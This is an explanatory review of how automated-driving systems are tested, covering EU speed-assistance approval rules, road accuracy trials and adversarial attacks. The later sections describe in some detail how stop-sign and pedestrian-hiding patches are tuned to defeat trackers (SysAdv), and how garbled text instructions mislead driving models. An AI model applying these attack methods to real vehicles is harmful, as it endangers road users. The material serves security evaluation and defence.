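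Cao and colleagues checked their method by comparing the scores it gave 83 planners with the planners' results in nuPlan, a closed-loop simulator. The new score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method. The distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had almost no correlation with closed-loop results. The comparison supports the method as a test of planning, but it cannot show whether the method predicts the effect of a detector's errors, because nuPlan gives planners the true positions of all objects.

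Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected published results from systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. They used rank correlations, which compare the order of the systems:

| NAVSIM measure | Rank correlation with the Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.90 |
| Progress along the route | 0.83 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Time to collision | 0.59 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |

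Across seven systems, the correlation between driving performance and distance from the human driver's path, an older measure, was −0.36. A negative correlation is expected because a smaller distance should mean better driving, but one this weak could easily arise by chance.

The overall score predicts the Bench2Drive ranking well, although the table covers only eight systems, which also differ in their sensors and training data. Collision avoidance predicts it poorly, partly because all eight systems scored almost the same (97.8 to 99.5 out of 100) and partly because Bench2Drive penalises slow driving. A system called SafeDrive had the best results for collisions, drivable area and time to collision but came only fifth in Bench2Drive, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute to its caution. A benchmark score that rewards progress is therefore a poor substitute for a violation or collision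 rate as a measure of safety.

Open-loop scores may be more useful for comparing versions of one system. Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite a study by the robotaxi company Waymo, which found that closed-loop failures fell predictably as open-loop error fell within one family of models, but that this relationship did not hold between different families.

### The same attack in both kinds of test

In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked two NVIDIA driving models, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. The models receive camera images and a short text instruction, write a brief explanation of the planned action, and output a path. The attack changed only the text instruction, using typing errors, scrambled words and random capitals.

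The open-loop test used 195 recorded scenes, with up to 100 garbled versions of the text for each. An attack on the path counted as successful if any version increased the path's error by more than 1 m. The closed-loop test used 50 scenes in AlpaSim, a simulator that produces realistic images from recorded drives, with one randomly garbled version of the text each time the model ran. In this test, an attack counted as successful if, for several steps in a row, the car strayed clearly farther from the reference path than in a run with clean text.

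| Attack success rate | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the written explanation, open loop | 83.6% | 42.2% |
| Changed the path, open loop | 33.6% | 11.5% |
| Changed the path, closed loop | 72.0% | 48.0% |

The explanation changed much more often than the path, so a test of the explanation alone would have exaggerated the effect on driving. The path changed more often in the closed loop, even though the attacker could not pick the best of 100 versions there. The two path rates are defined differently, so the size of the increase means little, but deviations that build up over a drive would produce an increase.

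Even a changed path seldom led to a crash. For Alpamayo 1, a rate of 72% means 36 of the 50 scenes, but the attacks added only about three or four collisions. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and it did so less often under some attacks. Teymoorianfard and colleagues warn against reading this as an improvement, because pushing a car off an already unstable course can hide one failure and introduce another. A tester who compares only the totals with and without an attack could miss this, but could find it by comparing each scene with its own clean run and counting each type of failure separately.

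The closed loop made the effect on the path larger in *ReasonBreak*, but Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite for most of their attacks in *Dynamic Deception*. They removed the stop sign from a junction in CARLA and placed pedestrians there in shirts with a pattern meant to look like a stop sign to the software. They disguised the pattern as a red camellia and either put all of it on one shirt or split it between two pedestrians. The car used SimLingo, the only one of 27 available driving programs that reacted correctly to stop signs. An attack succeeded if the car stopped completely and SimLingo reported a stop sign as the reason.

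| Pedestrians | Stop-sign reports per run | Complete stops in 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| One, standing, with the pattern | 18.2 | 0 |
| One, walking, with the pattern | 11.4 | 0 |
| Two, standing, with the pattern | 25.8 | 0 |
| Two, walking, with the pattern | 22.3 | 5 |
| Two, walking, with a plain camellia | 23.0 | 3 |
| Two, walking, with ordinary shirts | 13.0 | 1 |

The number of false reports did not predict whether the car would stop. The two standing pedestrians caused the most false reports but never stopped the car. The walking pair kept pace with the car, so the pattern stayed in view longer. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues suggest that this slowed the car before the junction and made a complete stop more likely.

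The evidence that walking matters is stronger than the evidence that the pattern does. If walking made no difference, a gap as large as five stops against none would arise by chance about 3% of the time. If the pattern made no difference compared with the plain camellia, a gap as large as five stops against three would arise by chance about 65% of the time. SimLingo also reported a stop sign six times per run when the sign was gone and nobody was at the junction, so the junction itself probably caused some of the reports.

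## Speed-limit recognition as a legal requirement, 2021 to 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the technical requirements and approval tests for intelligent speed assistance (ISA). Most of the tests check whether the car displays the right speed limit, and few check what the car then does. The regulation has applied to newly approved models since 6 July 2022. The EU extended the requirement to all new cars on 7 July 2024, the date that Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham clarifies new EU vehicle safety regulation* gives for the wider package of safety rules.

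### A warning or a limiter

Every ISA system has a speed limit information function, which determines and displays the limit using a camera, a map, roadside signals or a combination. The regulation calls this value the "perceived speed limit". The manufacturer adds either a warning function or a speed control function, which responds to the perceived limit whether or not it is correct.

| Response when the car exceeds the perceived limit | Latest start | Restrictions |
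|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then a sound | Light after 1.5 s, sound after 3 to 6 s | Sound lasts 5 s at most |
| Flashing light, then a vibrating or stiffer accelerator pedal | Light after 1.5 s, pedal after 3 to 6 s | Pedal feedback lasts 12 s at most |
| Stiffer accelerator pedal alone | 1.5 s | Lasts 20 s at most |
| Speed control | 1.5 s | Slows the car at no more than 3.0 m/s² |

The warning sound must start after three seconds if the car is at least 30% over the limit, and after six seconds if it is only just over. Speed control works mainly by cutting engine power, but in cars and vans it may also apply the brakes.

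Drivers can override the speed control by pressing the accelerator harder. Manufacturers may not require them to press it all the way down, unless a driver has chosen that setting. After an override, the speed control stays suspended until, for example, the car slows to the limit or the perceived limit falls. Drivers can also switch ISA off, wholly or in part, but it comes back on each time they start the car.

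If an ISA system reads a 50 km/h sign as 80, the car does not speed up by itself, but the driver gets no warning between 50 and 80 km/h. If it reads the sign as 20, the speed control may slow the car unnecessarily. A reading that is too high is more dangerous when cruise control uses it to set the car's speed, as in McAfee's tests of older Teslas. The regulation does not require greater accuracy from cars that use the reading in this way.

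### The catalogue of signs

An annex lists each country's speed limit signs, with the reading expected for each category of vehicle. Some signs have no number. In Belgium, for instance, a car should read the sign at the edge of a town as 50 km/h.

For some signs, the catalogue accepts a reading that is legally wrong. The speed limit outside Belgian towns depends on the region. When a car leaves a town, the catalogue's expected reading is 90 km/h, but the system may use 70 where that is the legal limit if it can tell which region it is in. The approval test counts a reading as correct if it matches either the catalogue or the law, so showing 90 on one of these 70 km/h roads is not counted as an error.

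### The approval tests

| Test | Where the limit comes from | What the testers check |
|---|---|---|
| Signs with a number | Real signs | Display |
| Signs without a number, or with a crossed-out number | Real signs | Display |
| Long drive on public roads | Real signs and roads | Display |
| Warning function | A real sign | Timing of the warning |
| Speed control function | A value set for the test | Speed of the vehicle |

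For the first test, an independent testing organisation chooses at least three different signs, including an electronic one, and makes sure the car's map does not include their positions. A driver passes each sign at a steady speed above its limit. The car must display the right number for every sign no later than two seconds after passing it, which is 28 m at 50 km/h and 72 m at 130 km/h. Conditions are favourable, with undamaged and uncovered signs, a clear view of each sign for the driver for at least one second (20 frames at 20 frames a second), and no fog, heavy rain or blinding sun. The second test is much the same. The manufacturer submits documents to cover the rest of the catalogue.

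The road test is 400 km long, although the testers may stop after 300 km if the result has settled. Urban roads, other ordinary roads and motorways must each make up at least a quarter of the route, and at least 15% of the distance must be in darkness. The score is

TP_D = (distance with the correct limit / total distance) × 100%

A car passes if it shows the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each type of road. On a 400 km route, it can therefore show the wrong limit for up to 40 km. The size of the error doesn't affect the score.

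The testers leave out of the score any distance where the speed limit depends on a sign that is partly hidden, turned the wrong way, missing or ambiguous, or that applies only at certain times or in certain weather. If the car gets the limit right on such a stretch, the manufacturer can ask the testers to include it, which can only raise the score. The signs left out are among those that a camera is most likely to get wrong.

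Scoring by distance also gives little weight to short zones. Suppose a 10 km country road passes through two villages, each 500 m long. A car that misses both village limits but recovers at each exit is right for 90% of the distance. It is wrong at two of the four limit changes, so it would score 50% if scored by changes. A car that missed every village would fail the separate minimum for urban roads, but that minimum still allows the wrong limit on a fifth of the urban distance.

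The three display tests are in effect open-loop, because the driver sets the speed whatever the display shows. The warning test checks whether the car responds to a real sign by warning the driver with a sound or through the pedal. Its timing is generous, since a car that passes a 50 km/h sign at 65 km/h is allowed two seconds to determine the limit and three more to sound the warning, by which time it is 90 m past the sign. If the car has cruise control, the testers repeat the test with it on, and the car can pass by either warning the driver or trying to slow down. The cruise-control test is the closest the required tests come to a closed loop that includes the camera.

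Only the speed control tests measure the vehicle's speed in detail, and they bypass the camera because the testers set the perceived limit directly. The car runs on a track or on rollers. With the limit set to 50 km/h, it must settle between 45 and 50 km/h, and similar tests use limits of 80 and 130 km/h. In another test, the limit drops from 80 to 50 km/h while the car is travelling at 70 to 79 km/h, and the intervention must start within 1.5 seconds, plus the time allowed for reading a sign. Further tests check the off switch and the override. Combining the sign tests with the speed control tests would cover the whole chain from reading the sign to controlling the speed, but this is optional. No test gives the controller a wrong limit.

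After approval, the manufacturer must also, for 14 years after building the car, keep the system as accurate as the road test requires. Map updates must be available at least once a year and are free for the first seven years.

### Accuracy on British roads

In 2026, Thatcham Research, a British research centre funded by motor insurers, tested three cars on a little over 4,500 miles (7,200 km) of varied roads. It measured the share of distance with the correct limit, as in the EU test, and also whether the display was right each time the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results:

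| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

All three cars showed the correct limit over more than 90% of the distance, but the MG was wrong at about one limit change in four. The BMW was wrong at 9.7% of changes but over only 1.6% of the distance, so a typical error covered about a sixth of the average stretch between changes. For the MG it was about a third. The two error rates would be equal if every error lasted until the next change and the stretches were of similar length, so either the cars corrected their readings fairly soon or the errors fell on short stretches, where limits are often low.

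The BMW made the fewest errors, but according to Thatcham engineer Yousif Al-Ani, they were much larger than the Tesla's, which were usually 10 mph too high or too low. Al-Ani attributed some of the Tesla's errors to poorer map data in the countryside and to LED signs.

*Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* (Awan, 2026) adds that all three cars displayed limits that do not exist in the UK, such as 5, 15 and 100 mph. Thatcham warned that such readings could cause harsh braking or acceleration if they reach the adaptive cruise control. Its published figures cover wrong displays but not unneeded braking, so they do not show how often this happens. Thatcham wants manufacturers to filter out limits that a country does not use. This would remove a 100 mph reading in the UK, but not a 30 mph sign misread as 60.

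The crash-test programme Euro NCAP had assessed a hybrid version of the MG ZS, the weakest car in Thatcham's test. According to its assisted-driving report, the car combines map data with the camera to handle fixed, variable and temporary limits. According to its safety rating, the driver can have the speed limiter set automatically. Both documents describe what the system is designed to do, and a car can have all these functions and still often show the wrong limit. Euro NCAP has since changed its procedures, and its testers will check the accuracy of speed-limit information on public roads for the first time, according to Auto Express.

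### When the system drives at the wrong limit

With ordinary ISA, the driver still controls the speed. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved it in April 2026, and Belgium and several other countries followed. In July the Belgian group Johanna.be, which campaigns for the safety of pedestrians and cyclists, tested it over three days and about 400 km. Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h segments around Brussels and averaged 44 km/h there. The screen showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h signs, but the system often gave the limit as 50 km/h.

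A test of the detector alone would have scored those signs as correct. The error came later, when the software decided which limit applied.

The test was small and came from a campaign group. RDW said it would consider the report, but that conclusions require a thorough evaluation of all the relevant information. Tesla did not respond to reporters, but had said in its own study that cars using the system do not speed excessively and match the surrounding traffic. Both accounts could be true if the surrounding traffic was also speeding.

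The car could have averaged 44 km/h while following either a 30 or a 50 km/h limit, because the system could then exceed the limit by up to 50%. That margin allowed 45 km/h under a limit of 30 and 75 km/h under a limit of 50. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved reducing the margin to 10%. The car can now drive at most 33 km/h in a 30 zone if the software has the right limit, but it can still drive 55 km/h there if the software uses a limit of 50.

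*Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that a Swedish transport authority had urged the EU to reject the software unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, expected EU member states to vote, possibly on 15 December 2026 (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

### How the safety rules treat a misread sign

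UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision, and makes the driver responsible at all times. A system must always meet requirements worded "the system shall", but may sometimes miss those worded "the system shall aim to" because of the circumstances. For manoeuvres such as lane changes, the regulation allows for the possibility that a system cannot follow every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver to make up for this.

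But the same regulation warns that drivers might supervise a system less closely the better it works. Supervision was also harder in Johanna.be's test because a driver who checked the speed on the screen saw the same wrong limit that the car may have been using.

Approval under Regulation 171 combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring of cars in service. The regulation defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision that injures someone badly enough to need medical help or sets off an airbag or similar device. Following the wrong speed limit through a village does not count as one if the car hits nothing.

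The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, while the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a failed chip. If a camera on a motorway reads a sign meant for the exit lane, every part may be working as designed, and the hazard comes from the limits of the design. Developers who follow ISO 21448 identify the conditions that trigger such errors, assess what harm the vehicle's reaction could do, reduce the risk, and look for triggers they had missed. The harm depends on how the vehicle uses the reading, so an error that is tolerable on a display may be unacceptable if cruise control acts on it.

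The standard sets no minimum share of signs a car must read correctly. It also excludes cybersecurity threats, so it covers a faded sign but not one altered to attack a car's sign reader.

### Safety benefits and switched-off systems

The European Commission's case for intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is that even a slightly lower speed helps to avoid a crash or make it less severe. If two cars start braking equally hard at the same point, one at 50 km/h and the other at 55 km/h, the second is still doing 23 km/h where the first stops. Fleet World's *New government under pressure to adopt vehicle safety regulations* cites an ETSC estimate that ISA should reduce collisions by 30%, and a Norwegian study that found it the most effective technology available for reducing road injuries.

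These benefits depend on drivers leaving the system on. Al-Ani told Auto Express that inaccuracy is "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off", but Thatcham tested only the cars' accuracy and did not measure how many owners switch the system off. Auto Bild's *Assistenzsysteme im Auto* reports a study in which false alarms made drivers less willing to accept assistance systems in general. The road-safety charity Brake found considerable support for ISA and similar features, but also a sizable gap between how many cars have them and how many drivers use them. It called for designs that do not annoy drivers.

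If ISA prevented 30% of collisions among drivers who leave it on, and half of all drivers switched it off, it would reduce collisions by 15% overall. The reduction would be smaller if the fastest drivers, who hear the most warnings, were the most likely to switch it off.

Complaints reveal only some of the errors. A driver who keeps to a 50 km/h limit gets a false warning if the car reads 30, but notices nothing if it reads 70, an error that removes the warning a speeding driver needs. A manufacturer could therefore reduce complaints by favouring the higher of two possible limits, but this would make the car less safe. Al-Ani suggested requiring cars to be right at 90% of limit changes, which would count both kinds of error. Of the three cars Thatcham tested, only the BMW would pass.

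The regulation also requires manufacturers to report the share of driving time or distance with ISA switched off, how often drivers override the limit, and, where applicable, how long they leave the system on before switching it off. From July 2024, national authorities had to send combined figures to the European Commission at least every six months for two years. These figures can show how common switching off is, but not whether drivers do it because of false warnings or because they want to speed.

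## Stop-sign attacks judged by what the car does, 2023

In 2022 and 2023, researchers at the University of California, Irvine, took attacks from earlier papers that hide stop signs from a car's detection system, fed the resulting detection errors into a simulated car, and counted how often it drove over the stop line. No EU approval test makes the comparable check of giving a car's speed controller a wrong limit.

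*SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on self-driving software, includes a first version of the experiment. It tested RP2, SIB (the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*) and ShapeShifter (a 2018 attack on Faster R-CNN). The car approached at 10 to 30 mph. Its tracker confirmed a sign after four detections and dropped it after 40 misses, and its planner braked at 3.4 m/s². RP2 and SIB never caused a violation. ShapeShifter hid the sign in more than 90% of frames within 10 m, but the car ran the sign only at 10 mph. The tracker had already confirmed the sign by the time the attack became effective. Forty misses take two seconds, and a car covers 9 m in that time at 10 mph and 27 m at 30 mph, so only the 10 mph car spent long enough in the last 10 m for the tracker to drop the sign.

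In 2023, Wang and colleagues based the experiment on film of printed signs. They had rendered two of the attacks as computer graphics. They could not reproduce the third, SIB, so they used its published success rates.

### Printed signs and a simulated car

Wang and colleagues chose the attack with the best published results for each of four detectors. They used RP2 against YOLO v2, SIB against YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN, and the 2022 attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (FTE) against YOLO v5. They also tried FTE on YOLO v3. None of the original teams supplied their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt RP2 and FTE and printed SIB from images that the SIB team shared. Their RP2 sign fooled YOLO v2 in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet, close to the 63.5% in the original paper.

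The researchers printed the signs at full size, put them beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 m down to 4 m, the distance at which a stop line leaves the camera's view. The phone moved along the driving lane, whereas in earlier studies the camera had moved straight towards the sign. They divided the approach into nine distance bands, each 5 m long except the last, and calculated each detection rate from at least 400 frames.

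The car drove in LG's SVL simulator, on a map of San Francisco at noon on a sunny day. In each frame, the test program deleted the simulator's correct detection of the sign with the probability measured on film for that distance to the sign. The remaining detections went to a Kalman tracker, then to a planner from Apollo, and then to the type of PID speed controller that OpenPilot uses. Wang and colleagues tested speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs from different starting positions for each combination of attack, detector and speed.

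### High attack scores without violations

None of the attacks caused a violation at any speed. The table compares their scores with the share of frames in which the same detector missed an ordinary stop sign. The last column is calculated from Wang and colleagues' published detection rates.

| Attack and detector | Attacked sign missed | Ordinary sign missed |
|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 71.2% | 66.4% |
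| FTE, YOLO v3 | 53.3% | 44.5% |
| SIB, YOLO v3 | 53.1% | 44.5% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 41.0% | 26.0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0% |

Each figure is the average of the nine distance bands. RP2, the attack with the highest score, raised YOLO v2's miss rate by less than five percentage points. This detector never finds an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 m, so the patch could make no difference for more than half of the approach. Between 10 and 20 m, YOLO v2 found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one. The attacks therefore achieved less than their scores suggest, which partly explains the lack of violations.

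Wang and colleagues give a different reason: the attacks failed in the critical range, which runs from the car's shortest braking distance, d_min, to the farthest distance at which the detector still finds an ordinary sign. Their example is SIB on YOLO v3 at 30 mph, where d_min is about 15 m. The detector missed the attacked sign in every frame beyond 25 m, but found it in 38.2% of frames between 20 and 25 m and in 90.4% between 15 and 20 m. A car at 30 mph records about seven frames in those last 5 m, which is usually enough to confirm the sign just before the car must brake.

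### What an attack has to do to the tracker

A hiding attack can make the car run the sign in two ways. It can stop the tracker from ever confirming the sign, or it can make the tracker drop a confirmed sign before the car reaches d_min. Dropping requires an unbroken run of misses. If the detector misses a share m of frames, and the misses are independent, the probability that n particular frames in a row are all misses is m^n:

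| Share of frames missed | Six misses in a row | 40 misses in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 89% | 45% |
| 90% | 53% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 1.6% | less than one in a trillion |
| 9.6% | less than one in a million | practically zero |

In the SIB example, the detector missed the sign in 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 m. Even Apollo's tracker, which drops a sign after six misses, would almost never lose the sign in that range. An attack has to work in nearly every frame to have much effect on the tracker.

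Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), who are not the team behind FTE, had already made a similar argument in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*. For a 30-frame-per-second camera and a tracker that drops an object after 60 consecutive misses, they concluded that an attack needs a success rate above 98%. This threshold is 59 divided by 60. If misses are independent at that rate, 60 in a row occur only about 36% of the time. The threshold also depends heavily on the tracker, since one that drops an object after six consecutive misses would lose it about half the time at a miss rate of 89%.

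The same paper shows that a tracker can also help an attacker. When an attack made the detector report a vehicle slightly to one side of its true position, the tracker estimated a false direction of movement and lost the real vehicle. This worked almost every time with three manipulated frames, while attacks that only hid the vehicle for three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 recorded video clips, without a driving loop.

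For the stop signs, confirmation was the weaker point. If the tracker needs four hits in a row to confirm a sign, and frames are independent, the measured rates for SIB on YOLO v3 imply that it would confirm the sign in time on about 90% of approaches at 30 mph. The car would run the sign on the other 10%, but a series of ten runs would show no violation about a third of the time. The attack may therefore have had a small effect that the experiment had too few runs to detect.

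### Designing an attack around the car

Wang and colleagues then asked whether an attack would work better if its designer took the car into account. Their method, SysAdv, keeps the existing attack techniques but changes the sign sizes for which the computer tunes the pattern. Earlier attacks gave every size in a range the same weight, although a camera on a moving car records some sizes more often than others.

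This follows from the camera formula s = f·L/D (image width from focal length, real width and distance). A car that starts at distance D₀ and drives at constant speed v, with a camera taking η frames a second, is at distance D₀ − v·F/η after F frames. Setting this equal to f·L/s and solving for F gives the number of frames recorded by the time the sign reaches size s:

F = (η/v)·(D₀ − f·L/s)

The derivative gives the number of frames per unit of size:

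dF/ds = η·L·f/(v·s²)

The number of frames in which a sign appears at width s is therefore proportional to 1/s², so a sign appears 50 pixels wide four times as often as 100 pixels wide. Speed and frame rate change the total number of frames but not these proportions. The derivation assumes constant speed, so it holds only until the car brakes, but a hiding attack has to work before then anyway.

In the simulator, YOLO v2 could detect an ordinary sign at widths from 30 to 416 pixels. By the 1/s² rule, about 75% of the frames in that range show the sign at less than 100 pixels. Uniform weighting puts only 18% of the tuning into those sizes and the rest into the close-up views that make up the other quarter of the frames.

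The second change tunes the pattern only for sign sizes that occur within the critical range, so the pattern does not have to work at distances where it cannot affect the outcome. Wang and colleagues illustrated the benefit by tuning RP2 for two ranges of sizes in the simulator. The pattern tuned for the full range hid the sign in 98.6% of frames between 4 and 5 m, where the car can no longer stop, but in at most 1% between 10 and 20 m. The pattern tuned for sizes up to 100 pixels did poorly at 4 to 5 m but hid the sign in 68% of frames between 10 and 15 m and 81% between 15 and 20 m.

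### Violations with the redesigned attacks

Wang and colleagues printed new signs, filmed them and repeated the simulation. They also tested each change separately:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | 1/s² weighting only | Critical range only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
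| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 30% | 40% | 100% |

On average, the weighting alone produced violations in 20% of runs, the restriction alone in about 28%, and both together in about 70%. The averages for the separate changes depend heavily on YOLO v2, the weakest detector. Excluding it lowers them to 6% and 14%, but lowers the average for both together only to 66%. The changes also reinforced each other in their effect on detection. Between 20 and 25 m, YOLO v5 missed the original FTE sign in 11.8% of frames. The weighting raised this to 13.9%, the restriction to 32.7%, and both together to 93.4%.

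The redesigned attacks worked better at higher speeds. At 35 mph, the tracker must confirm the sign before the car is about 20 m away. Between 35 and 20 m, YOLO v5 missed the redesigned sign in about 98% of frames, compared with 53% for the original attack. At 25 mph, the tracker can confirm the sign as late as about 10 m away, and between 15 and 10 m YOLO v5 missed the same redesigned sign in only 4.3% of frames.

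The sign used against YOLO v5 at 30 and 35 mph caused no violations at 25 mph, so Wang and colleagues tuned a second one, adding a term that favours smooth patterns. This second sign produced the 10% in the table. It worked in 42.1% of frames between 10 and 15 m, but in only 23.8% between 20 and 25 m, where the first had worked in 93.4%. An attacker would therefore have to guess the car's speed before choosing a sign.

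ShapeShifter had shown the opposite pattern in 2022, working only at the lowest speed. That attack had to make the tracker drop a sign it had already confirmed, which takes time. The redesigned attacks mostly prevent confirmation. Wang and colleagues also tested the redesigned FTE attack at 35 mph with a tracker that allows 40 misses, and the car ran the sign in all ten runs. At that speed, the car travels 31 m during 40 misses. YOLO v5 detects even an ordinary sign only within 40 m, so the tracker could not have confirmed the sign and then dropped it by the time the car was 20 m from it.

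SysAdv gave later researchers a harder test for their defences, and Wu and colleagues were among those who used it.

### Hiding a pedestrian

Wang and colleagues also applied their method to an existing attack that hides a person wearing a patterned T-shirt. This time they inserted the patterns into the film digitally. The table shows the share of runs in which the car hit the pedestrian, first with the original attack and then with the redesigned one:

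| Speed | YOLO v2 | YOLO v3 | YOLO v5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 20%, then 50% | 0%, then 50% | 0%, then 70% |
| 30 mph | 100%, then 100% | 50%, then 100% | 10%, then 80% |
| 35 mph | 100%, then 100% | 80%, then 100% | 60%, then 90% |

The average collision rate in the pedestrian tests rose from 47% to 82%, which supports the method. But an attack designed without considering the rest of the car still led to a collision in almost half of the runs, so the finding that detector-level attacks have no effect on driving does not extend from stop signs to pedestrians.

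Wang and colleagues give no collision rates for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how much of either figure is due to the attack. With YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph, the car hit the pedestrian in every run under both versions of the attack. At 35 mph, YOLO v2 detects even an ordinary stop sign too late for the car to stop, and it may also detect ordinary pedestrians too late.

### Gentler braking

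The original stop-sign attacks caused no violations in a car that could brake at 6.0 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Wang and colleagues repeated the test of FTE on YOLO v5 at 35 mph with two braking rates and three trackers:

| Tracker | Original, 6.0 m/s² | Original, 3.4 m/s² | Redesigned, 6.0 m/s² | Redesigned, 3.4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo: 4 hits, 6 misses | 0% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
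| Autoware.AI: 3 hits, 5 misses | 0% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Research design: 4 hits, 40 misses | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% |

With gentler braking, the original attack led to violations in 11 of 30 runs, including some under each of the three trackers, compared with none under harder braking. If the braking rate made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The differences between the trackers are much less certain. With ten runs per tracker, a gap as large as 20% against 50% would arise by chance about a third of the time if the trackers were equally vulnerable.

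The lower rate is more realistic for everyday driving. TxDOT's *Stopping Sight Distance*, part of the Texas road design manual, recommends 3.4 m/s² for calculating stopping distances because about 90% of drivers brake harder than that and can still steer on a wet road. A planner that brakes comfortably for stop signs would use a similar rate. The claim that published attacks cannot make a car run a stop sign therefore holds only if the car brakes hard when it detects the sign late.

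But the original attack may not have caused all 11 violations. A car braking at 3.4 m/s² from 35 mph needs 36 m to stop, and YOLO v5 detected an ordinary sign in only a quarter of frames between 35 and 40 m, and in none farther away. The car would therefore be unlikely to confirm even an ordinary sign in time. Wang and colleagues report no runs with an ordinary sign at this braking rate, so the number of violations the attack added is unknown.

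The car stopped in most runs, even though YOLO v5 never detected the attacked sign beyond 35 m. If the car could not brake harder than 3.4 m/s², it should have crossed the line every time. Perhaps the speed controller braked harder than the planner's setting when it was late, or the simulated stop line was some way beyond the sign. Either would make the car safer than the nominal braking rate implies.

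### Excluded cases and small samples

Wang and colleagues compared the original and redesigned attacks only where the car always stopped for an ordinary sign, which excluded YOLO v2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLO v3 at 35 mph. The exclusion makes sense for measuring the effect of an attack, but the fact that the car did not always stop for an ordinary sign in those cases matters for judging its safety.

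It also conflicts with their table for the original attacks, which lists no violations for ordinary signs with any detector at any of the three speeds. This is hard to believe for YOLO v2 at 35 mph, since the car needs just over 20 m to stop and the detector never found the sign beyond 20 m. If the exclusions are right, only 11 of the 15 combinations of attack, detector and speed can show whether an original attack made a difference.

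Each violation rate comes from ten runs, so 10% means one run with a violation, and ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. The large effects are not in doubt, because if redesigning an attack made no difference, it would be almost impossible for one version to cause violations in all ten runs and the other in none. But the 10% for YOLO v5 at 25 mph could easily be chance.

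*Demo* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) lists six printed signs for the original attacks and ten for SysAdv, or about one per design. Ten runs with the same sign differ in starting position and random deletions, but not in print, weather or camera, so they cannot show how much the result would vary if someone reprinted the sign or filmed it on a cloudy day. The filming was probably also much slower than normal driving, because a car at 30 mph records seven frames in 5 m and Wang and colleagues had at least 400. Slow filming leaves out most of the motion blur that a real car's camera would record.

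### Random deletions and persistent misses

The simulation decided separately for each frame whether to delete the detection, although real misses tend to persist. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, give the example of a tracked car that a lidar detector missed three times in a row. A tracker that treated misses as independent, each with a probability of 5%, would calculate only an 11% chance that the car still existed, compared with 87.5% for a tracker that allowed for persistent misses.

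The stop-sign results could change considerably if misses persist from frame to frame. In the SIB example, the detector missed the sign in 9.6% of frames between 15 and 20 m. If those misses are scattered at random, they hardly matter. But the same percentage could also occur if the attack fails completely on nine approaches out of ten and works in every frame on the tenth, perhaps because of the angle of the sun. The car would then run the sign about 10% of the time. Researchers could distinguish these cases with film of many separate approaches, but not with a single detection rate per distance band.

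Piazzoni and colleagues found that the length of the gaps in detection matters more than the detection rate, which made no further difference to collisions once it was above about 75%. The longest run of misses within the critical range would therefore be a more informative score. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* counts consecutive misses in its safety argument for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash.

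### From the simulator to a real car

The evidence that SVL resembles reality comes mostly from the earlier experiment in *SoK*. The researchers drove past a printed ShapeShifter sign 20 times at 10 mph and compared the detector's confidence in each frame with its confidence in the simulator. The average correlation was 0.75. This is some evidence that the simulator's images are realistic, but Wang and colleagues replaced the detections from those images with detection rates from film. The comparison provides little evidence about whether the simulated tracker, planner and brakes behave like those of a real car.

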